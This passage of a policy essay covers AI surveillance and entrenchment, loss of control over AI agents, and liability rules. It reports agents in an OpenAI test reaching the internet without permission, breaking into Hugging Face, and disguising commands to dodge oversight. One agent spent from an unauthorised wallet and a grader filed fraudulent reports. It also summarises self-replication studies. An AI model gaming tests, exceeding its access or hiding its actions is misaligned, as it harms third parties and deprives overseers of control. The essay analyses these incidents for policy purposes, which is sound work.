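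Purchases and unrest might both have risen for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a natural experiment. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest goes ahead, but it is unlikely to change the police software budget directly. Using only the variation in unrest that the weather predicted, they found a larger response, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

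Beraja and colleagues tested whether the AI that security agencies bought helped to prevent unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose security agencies already had more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. Security agencies that had bought more AI also later hired fewer police staff. This is some evidence that AI can replace people whose cooperation a ruler used to need, although the police still employed many of them.

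The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with high unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, and it became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a possible cycle in which the government buys AI to control unrest and its purchases pay for better AI.

The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years before the period they studied, so the results can't show that AI would entrench a government that voters can remove. The counts of unrest come from news reports, so if surveillance made people less willing to talk to journalists, some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. In November 2022, people protested against Covid restrictions in several closely watched Chinese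 cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Their political institutions tended to deteriorate at around the same time. This does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that already plans to weaken its courts has good reason to buy surveillance AI first.

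### How often countries recover

People have often regained freedoms that looked lost. In Zambia, Edgar Lungu's government restricted speech and assembly and appeared secure. But Lungu lost the 2021 election to Hakainde Hichilema, whose supporters had organised quietly in response to the repression.

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, counted how often autocratisation is reversed. Autocratisation is a substantial and sustained decline in democratic features such as fair elections and free speech. It can happen in a democracy or an already authoritarian country. A turnaround, which later work calls a U-turn, is a decline closely followed by a substantial move back towards democracy that is partly a reaction to the decline.

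Researchers found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, in which a country moved back towards democracy after a decline. These made up 48 percent of all episodes of autocratisation, and 70 percent over the last 30 years. In 93 percent of turnarounds, the country ended up at least about as democratic as before. Of the 44 turnarounds that started in democracies, 39 included a period of autocracy, and almost all of those countries became democracies again. On average, the recovery began about five years after the decline did.

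The figures are less encouraging for declines that began in democracies. V-Dem, the research institute in Gothenburg that compiles the underlying data, reports that 46 percent of these declines since 1900, and 42 percent of those in the last 30 years, ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down. These two figures don't show an increase, although V-Dem says such recoveries are becoming more common. Among countries where democracy broke down in the last 30 years, 54 percent restored it through a U-turn.

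These shares leave out many dictatorships that eventually fell. Nord and colleagues count a U-turn only if the recovery starts within five years of the end of the decline. They exclude Ghana, for example, where Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup at the end of 1981 and democratisation began in 1992. A decline without a U-turn is therefore not necessarily permanent.

A U-turn back to democracy may not last either. Nearly 90 percent of the countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to maintain their regained level of democracy for five years. Autocratisation can leave behind repressive laws that a later government finds useful. The evidence that rulers often lose power is stronger than the evidence that institutions fully recover.

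### Whether past reversals are a guide

Critics of the entrenchment argument can reasonably say that people have predicted permanent tyranny before and that tyrannies have usually ended. They have ended when rulers died, lost wars, misjudged elections or quarrelled with their generals.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that all these systems still relied on people. The reversals in the U-turn study fit this description. Nord and colleagues attribute them to citizens mobilising, voters turning against the government, members of the elite uniting to remove the ruler, or the ruler making a mistake. AI could make each of these less likely. Surveillance could identify organisers before a protest, AI officials could not join a rebellion, and good forecasts could help a ruler avoid some mistakes.

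How much this matters depends on how far AI lowers a regime's chance of falling. A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling each year lasts ten years on average and has about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty. If AI lowers the annual chance to 8 percent, the average rises only to twelve and a half years. If AI lowers it to 1 percent, the average rises to a hundred years, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 60 percent.

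The historical record is good evidence for the first of these figures, or at least for the claim that regimes which depend on people tend not to last forever. We can't use it to judge which of the other two is more realistic, because no government has yet run without human soldiers and officials. The Chinese study is evidence that surveillance has some effect, but not that it cuts the risk of removal by anything close to tenfold. For now, the idea that AI could make a regime nearly permanent is hypothetical.

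AI could also help the opposition. Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that social media helped protest movements in many countries. A language model could help a small newspaper search leaked documents or a prisoner write an appeal. A ruler who relies on AI also depends on chips, electricity and engineers, and perhaps on foreign suppliers who can cut him off. But the government will often have more computers than its opponents and can restrict what they use.

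### Whether restrictions concentrate power

Another objection is that rules meant to prevent a catastrophe could entrench power. If developers need a licence to build a frontier model, officials can favour their friends, and the few companies with licences face less competition. If only vetted users can reach the best systems, the rule creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Supporters of open weights can argue that publishing weights helps limit this concentration of power.

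Part of the objection has historical support, since US officials used export licensing to hold up Daniel Bernstein's encryption program for years. But that case did not lead to a takeover of the country. The possibility that AI licensing could help someone seize power is also hypothetical, like the coup that licensing is supposed to prevent.

The objection does show that two aims of regulation conflict. Reducing the risk of a pandemic means giving fewer people access to a model that could help start one, while preventing a coup means ensuring that no single group has the best systems to itself. Publishing the weights would serve the second aim but undermine the first, and a government with a million chips could still run far more copies than a newspaper with ten.

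As a compromise, Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing the most powerful systems among several independent institutions without giving them to everyone. For example, a legislature's auditors could use the same model as the president's office, with its advanced biology abilities blocked for both. Developers could also adopt safeguards that don't require anyone to choose which companies may compete, such as publishing rules on whose orders a model follows, letting outsiders test it for hidden loyalties, and keeping records that no single executive can delete.

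These safeguards work best in a country that already has independent courts and auditors. A ruler who controls the licensing agency can use it to shut down his opponents' AI companies, and one who controls the auditors can have a disloyal model certified as safe. Broad licensing powers are therefore most dangerous where entrenchment has already begun. Where courts are still independent, a law can reduce the danger by setting deadlines for officials, requiring them to publish reasons for their decisions and allowing appeals.

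A licence would also do little to prevent a coup if the regulator didn't check for that risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, mentions concentration of power as an example of a risk that developers should consider. But its four specified risks are weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could pass tests for all four and still sell the army a model that secretly obeys the company's chief executive, unless someone tested for that under one of those headings. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from the risks its own safety framework tracks.

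## Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The EU's voluntary code defines the risk in almost the same words. A model that secretly obeys a company's chief executive doesn't meet this definition, because someone still controls it. Most of the evidence so far comes from agents, which are models that can act through other software, for example by running programs or using websites, and can take many steps without a person approving each one.

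### Grades of lost control

The definition covers events of very different seriousness. An agent told to tidy an office's files might start deleting folders the manager wants to keep, and she might end the program a minute later. Another might find an unused account on a company's servers and keep running there for three months before anyone notices. A more capable agent might copy itself to other computers faster than people could find and delete the copies.

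People regain control of the agent in the office within a minute and of the one on the servers within three months. Loss of control is irreversible by definition only if nobody can ever stop the agent. Such an agent might still do little damage, while the agent in the office might have deleted the only copy of a contract before people regained control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would require extreme sacrifices and those where it would be impossible. This distinction matters less for policy than it seems to, because a harm is reversible only if people can tolerate what it takes to undo it. If the only way to stop an agent were to go without the internet for a year, it would make little sense to call the harm correctable.

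A company may also be able to stop an agent at any time but not know that it needs to. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number may include minor and brief episodes, so it is weak evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

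OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

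Part of the cause was that some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They gained nothing from the attack, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

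OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file, which starts the first message board |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time |
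| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI removes their access, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
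| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it stops the test and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI locks away the research model's weights and shuts down the last version it finds |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its agents were responsible. By then, at least 55 days had passed since the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

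Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

Accounts differ over who discovered OpenAI's role. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to OpenAI's own alert of 19 July, after which staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Even by the report's account, activity against OpenAI's own systems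 triggered that alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI's response therefore did not end that attack. METR found that activity fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why they ended. Hugging Face was also removing the intruders by then. In the earlier formula, *D* was nine days and *R* was up to nine more, but most of the harm to Hugging Face had happened by the third day. The remaining delay mattered mainly to OpenAI, because agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July.

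METR's numbers are estimates. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, although METR warns that such agents are often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, the agents being studied had successfully disguised some of their commands. METR saw this only on a small scale, but it is worrying because tracing a harm depends on trustworthy records.

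### What Hugging Face could restore

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords and access keys. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. If a model had been altered, thousands of people might have downloaded it before anyone noticed, and Hugging Face could not have recalled their copies.

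Hugging Face could not make everything the agents had seen secret again. The agents downloaded four of its private code repositories, and one agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face can change a stolen password so that it no longer works, but it has no similar fix for stolen source code. It can delete the public dataset, and OpenAI can delete whatever its agents took, but neither company can be sure that nobody else made a copy first.

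This harm was mostly reversible and probably compensable, and its source was recallable. But the attack gave agents access to a company whose files many other organisations use. What the agents were looking for may have kept the permanent damage small as much as the defences they met did.

### Breaches that came to light late

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April. KPBS reports that Meta has also found that its AI systems broke into places they should not have. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching old records for similar behaviour and publishing what it found.

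By mid-October it had listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In June, for example, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September. A wallet's owner can usually be repaid, but only after someone has noticed the theft.

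The victim of an AI breach may see little of it, as the Australian government's experience shows. An agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics website in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

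The effects were small, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The website held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Australia is now considering a legal duty to report such incidents.

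Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days because it had software to detect unusual activity and people to investigate it. The Medicare website was old and less protected. Liability does little for victims like Services Australia, who may not know they have a claim until the party at fault tells them.

### Recalling an agent

A provider can stop an agent's computation by ending the programs that run the model. OpenAI did this quickly once it knew what to stop, though it did not find one remaining version of the research model until 29 July. Responders also have to undo any effects of the agent's actions that last after it stops.

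People responding to a loss of control over an AI system first have to revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If OpenAI had stopped the agents but left the accounts in place, another agent or a human criminal could have used them.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and program code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting every copy of the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this.

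Responders also have to remove software the agent has left running. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI ended six programs that agents had started and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. With the 22 accounts, that makes 339 items. If responders had an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one, they would have about a 3 percent chance of finding them all. OpenAI relied less on a perfect search by rebuilding the whole cluster, which removes even software that nobody has found.

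A company can't rebuild other people's computers in this way. In one of the breaches Anthropic disclosed, Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. A developer can withdraw the download and warn the owners, but the owners have to clean their own machines. This is manageable with 15 systems, but with 15 million it would be as hard as recalling a popular open-weight model.

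Finally, the developer has to account for every copy of the weights. OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, removed the copies it found elsewhere and began changing the keys protecting them. It also stopped work on models derived from the original. That was sensible because OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board was in use, deleting that board had not changed whatever the model had learned from it, and the agents built another soon after testing resumed.

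If an agent, or anyone else, had sent the weights to an outside computer, the other steps would not have been enough. A 500-gigabyte model with a trillion weights would take just over an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than four and a half days, giving staff time to notice. But the company has to set the limit before the transfer begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also includes protecting weights among its main recommendations to governments.

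### Evidence on self-replication

An agent that could copy its weights, find computers to run them on and keep the copies going would no longer depend on its developer. Researchers have tested parts of this ability.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University told agents built on two open-weight models to copy themselves. The agents produced a working copy in 50 percent of trials with one model and 90 percent with the other. The title is an overstatement, because the weights were already on the machine and nothing prevented the agents from copying them. Any computer virus can copy itself under such conditions, though a virus is much smaller and cannot adapt its plans when something goes wrong.

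*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them elsewhere and persisting there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

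The scoring can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model can score 50 percent over ten attempts while succeeding on only about 7 percent of individual attempts, and real replication requires it to complete every stage. But an unmonitored agent can keep trying. Separate tests can't show whether agents working together would do better, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

These results are too old to be reassuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more capable. They obtained credentials and administrator access from a real company without its permission. This is evidence that agents have some of the abilities needed to replicate, but not that they can complete the whole process. Getting into a server is much easier than finding enough specialised hardware to run a very large model for months without the hardware's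 owner noticing the load.

An AI agent that had copied itself onto other computers could still be eradicated. Suppose 1,000 copies exist and each makes one more every week. If defenders delete 60 percent of them at the end of each week, the number falls to 800 after the first week and to about one after seven months. If they delete only 40 percent, the number rises to 1,200 after the first week and 1,440 after the second, and the agent keeps spreading until it runs out of computers. Stopping it would therefore depend on the defenders' speed as much as on the agent's ability.

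### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers three measures that a government might in principle take quickly and alone if an AI system had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. The government could explode a nuclear weapon high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, try to shut down the internet worldwide, or release specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

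None of these measures is a dependable remedy, and all could seriously harm people. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable hospitals and water pumps, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosion for an attack. Shutting down the internet would separate the AI system's copies without deleting them, and would make it harder for engineers to work together. Tools made to hunt an AI system would do less harm if they worked, but people would have to keep control of them too. These are examples of what Gruetzemacher calls extremely costly recovery, and few people would find the harm tolerable.

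A government would also have to know what was attacking it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents, and one of their main needs was to identify the attacker. Hugging Face had the same problem on a small scale. When it announced the break-in, it knew that an AI system was responsible, but not which model or whose. A government in that position during international tension might have blamed a rival state before the developer had read its alerts.

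For cases where nobody could regain control, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in making other systems harder for an AI to attack. This investment has to come before the incident, but it would also help against ordinary hackers, so it could be worth the cost even if no AI system ever escapes permanently.

### Whether correction worked

These incidents give some support to the case for correcting harms afterwards. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, OpenAI stopped the agents once it had identified them, and the known damage was limited. The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test, not to survive. OpenAI told the maker of the exploited software about its flaws, and OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. A regulator would also have found it hard to write a rule in advance against agents making message boards out of folder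 names.

People eventually stopped every known agent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that escaped and stayed hidden would not appear on any list of incidents. A better reason to doubt that such an agent exists is that a large model is hard to run unnoticed.

The late discoveries also show how much correction depended on earlier preparation. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach only because it had kept records of old runs, and its review covered billions of them. According to the European Commission's code, information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident, so developers need to start recording that information in advance. Records are expensive to search as well as to keep. Information Age reports that OpenAI put the cost of its review at more than $500,000 a day, which a small company could hardly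 afford.

After the attack, OpenAI promised to rewrite its safety framework. It says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to the test. Monitoring can also fail, because the company often uses one AI model to check another. In the hospital data incident that Forlini describes, an automated grader did not consistently treat the agent's unauthorised access as a problem. In October, another grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

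One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning that might be the last. The agents researched how to disguise their transcripts, and later models may be better at doing so, which is a reason to take this view seriously. It is still a prediction, and developers have continued to find smaller incidents since the attack.

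Better alarms would not have been enough. Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June to the right test but let the test continue. The doubts about GPT-4o and Robodebt also reached people who could have acted but had no duty to. A rule requiring OpenAI to pause the test until someone had explained the alert might have prevented the attack, even if no one had predicted it.

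California's lawsuit against OpenAI may persuade developers to adopt such rules themselves. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and seeks penalties and a court order. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. If the state wins, the prospect of similar penalties could make the next developer more careful, provided people can still discover and stop what its agents do.

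A legal duty would also have to begin early enough to cover testing. Laws that require dangerous-capability tests before release are based on the assumption that the danger begins when the public gets the model. In this case, the test itself gave the agents their opportunity, and the model chiefly responsible was never going to be released, so a safety rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to it.

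## The argument from irreversible harm to rules in advance

The case for acting before an AI harm occurs has five premises:

1. People cannot undo some AI harms, or cannot recall their sources.
2. Some of these harms may be very large.
3. The threat of liability does too little to deter developers from causing them.
4. A rule in advance would reduce them.
5. The rule would cost less than the harm it prevented.

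If all five are true of the same harm, lawmakers should adopt the rule. A campaigner who cites a chatbot death to show that harm can be permanent, and a pandemic to show that it can be enormous, has not shown that all five are true of either one.

### Permanence and size

Some AI harms are permanent and nobody can recall published model weights, but neither fact is enough to justify a burdensome rule. The case for such a rule also depends heavily on how large the harm could be.

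Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to an AI system, so people have to rely on forecasts. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economics paper, notes that experts' and forecasters' estimates of AI's worst risks differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a rule would halve its likelihood. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent a year should value the rule at $5 billion a year. Someone who puts it at 0.01 percent should value it at $50 million. If the rule costs $500 million a year, the first person should support it and the second should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else.

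Some scholars try to avoid estimating how likely human extinction is by treating it as an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite benefit however unlikely it is. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the logic but doubt that it does much to settle whether to restrict AI, because a powerful system might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If restricting AI and allowing it could each lead to an infinite loss, we still have to ask which loss is more likely.

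### Harm that a developer cannot pay for

Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than its assets, so it expects to pay only $100 million. If the possible harm rose to $1 trillion, the company would still expect to pay $100 million.

The largest developers are worth much more than $10 billion, so they have more to lose. But much of that value depends on investors' confidence in their future, and a catastrophe might leave little for a court to collect. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks some kinds of misuse could bankrupt even the richest developers.

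His example is a developer that has $5 billion, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among several safety regimes. The totals below, in millions of dollars, follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
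| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a careful developer can avoid liability. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it expects to pay with the basic regime.

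He also says that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on these figures the incentive is too small. If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer has to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it will still prefer the basic regime at $60 million.

A rule in advance can require the comprehensive regime and penalise the developer for leaving it out, whether or not anything goes wrong. The developer saves $145 million by choosing the basic regime instead. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of just over $290 million makes the expected penalty larger than the saving. A company with $5 billion can pay that fine, though it could never pay $200 billion.

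Insurance and shared funds can help victims, but they don't solve the whole problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The insurance lets victims get some money quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage. Tran considers industry-wide compensation funds. If ten developers paid in $5 billion each, the fund could cover half of a $100 billion catastrophe. But it would weaken deterrence unless riskier developers had to contribute more.

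### Strict liability and near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rather strengthen liability than rely on detailed rules or approval. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that regulators need some agreement about the size of a risk before they can write a sensible rule, whereas a court can wait to see what harm occurs. If developers must pay for all of that harm, they have a reason to use their own expertise to find the best precautions, including ones no regulator has thought of.

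Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite, as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability. He considers negligence too narrow because he expects courts applying it to ask whether a developer carried out the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Shavell similarly observes that, under negligence, a careful driver faces no liability for making extra trips.

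Ramakrishnan thinks courts can ask that question. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Kierans and colleagues add a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio, although most tugboats then had none. A developer may therefore be negligent even if it follows its industry's customs. Courts could follow these precedents for frontier models, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

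Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that the same fault could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe.

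Making developers pay damages for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion in any one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can make developers account for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. If there are ten, the limit is $100 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need an approval system like the one for medicines. Scott Alexander's case for waiting on open weights depends on a similar hope that small disasters will come first.

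The attack on Hugging Face might count as a near miss, because it did limited damage but showed that OpenAI had lost control of capable agents. A court would then have to estimate how much worse it could have been. If experts disagree by a factor of 100, one court might set punitive damages at $50 million and another at $5 billion. Weil says courts will need better methods of estimating these risks. Until they have them, courts setting damages will face the same disagreement that he hopes lawmakers can avoid when writing rules.

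Strict liability could also discourage useful releases. Weil replies that if a model does more good than harm, its developer and customers should be willing to pay for the harm. This argument is reasonable for a closed service, whose provider can raise its prices. It is less convincing for published weights, because most of the benefit may go to people who pay the developer nothing, such as security researchers who use the model to find flaws. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it lets courts consider those wider benefits.

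### Why liability can discourage investigation

Ramakrishnan has a more general worry about liability, whether or not it is strict. A developer that investigates its model's risks creates documents it can show a jury as evidence that it was careful. But a victim's lawyer can use the same documents to argue that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which could lead to punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation.

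California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates the problem. The state cites what it says are the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents, and a company that had kept fewer records and never searched them would have had less to admit.

Makers of chemicals and drugs have similar reasons not to look closely for harms, but regulators can require them to test their products. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive especially dangerous in AI because a few companies hold so much of the expertise, and outsiders depend on them to discover the risks. *Robust Technology Regulation* points out that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to tell regulators truthfully what they believe.

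Legislatures could change some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it failed to look for the harm, hid it, or did not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. Liability for omitted precautions would encourage developers to copy one another's best precautions, but it would have no effect where every developer had omitted the same one.

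All these penalties depend on a victim discovering the harm and winning in court. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with independent people checking that they do. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are appearing.

The claim that liability deters too little is strongest for harms that come with few warnings and would cost more than any company could pay. A pandemic started with help from an AI model would probably fit this description. Deaths linked to chatbots fit it less well, because a large developer can afford the damages if families can prove their cases.

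### Whether a rule in advance would work

Tran argues that even a sophisticated list of risks cannot reliably include harms that appear only when people use a system. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act as an example of how badly lawmakers can predict technology. Congress passed it in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

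This is a good objection to a rule that depends on predicting a particular harm, but a weaker one to a duty to keep records, or to pause a test until someone has explained an alert, as OpenAI could have done before the attack on Hugging Face. Weil says that no set of rules short of a global ban on AI beyond some level of capability could guarantee the safety of frontier AI. He is probably right, but a rule that only makes the harm less likely can still be worth having.

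A rule in one country may also move the danger to another. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting innovation in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. How much this matters depends on the source of the harm. If American law makes a laboratory contain its agents properly, the laboratory's neighbours are safer whatever happens in China. A rule against publishing a model's weights, however, may only delay the harm until a foreign company publishes a similar model.

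### The value of keeping a choice open

The drawbacks of even an effective rule may outweigh its benefits, and one of the main drawbacks is delay. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden disadvantage when people expect to learn more later. A government that dams a wild valley can't act on what it later learns about the valley's value. The benefit of being able to act on new information is called option value.

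Suppose a release brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does harm of 60 in each period. After the first period, people learn whether it is dangerous. The first period is worth 4 on average, which is the benefit of 10 minus 10 percent of 60.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a system that the developer can withdraw | 4 | 9 | 13 |
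| Release a system that nobody can withdraw | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn about the danger meanwhile | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second period is worth 9 when people know about the danger and can act on it, because they earn 10 if the system is safe and stop or avoid the release if it isn't. Being able to withdraw the system is therefore worth 5.

If nobody can withdraw the system, waiting is better than releasing it only if the government learns something in the meantime. A government that delays a release for a year without paying for research gives up 4 and gains nothing. Waiting with a probability *p* of learning the truth is worth 4 + 5*p*, so in this example it is better than an unrecallable release only if *p* is above 80 percent.

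The case for waiting is stronger the longer the harm would last. Over ten periods instead of two, the unrecallable release is worth 40, while waiting one period and learning the truth is worth 81.

Waiting can also be the better choice when the system is recallable, if the first period is dangerous enough. If the possible harm is 110 a period instead of 60, releasing a recallable system is worth 8, while waiting and learning is still worth 9. An example is a closed model that might start a pandemic before anyone switched it off.

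### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists disagree about whether people learn much about AI by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that adopt it may be unable to switch back. They suggest this could happen if schools adopted systems like ChatGPT and then found that students were learning less.

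In their model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, expand slowly, and speed up once people are fairly sure it is safe.

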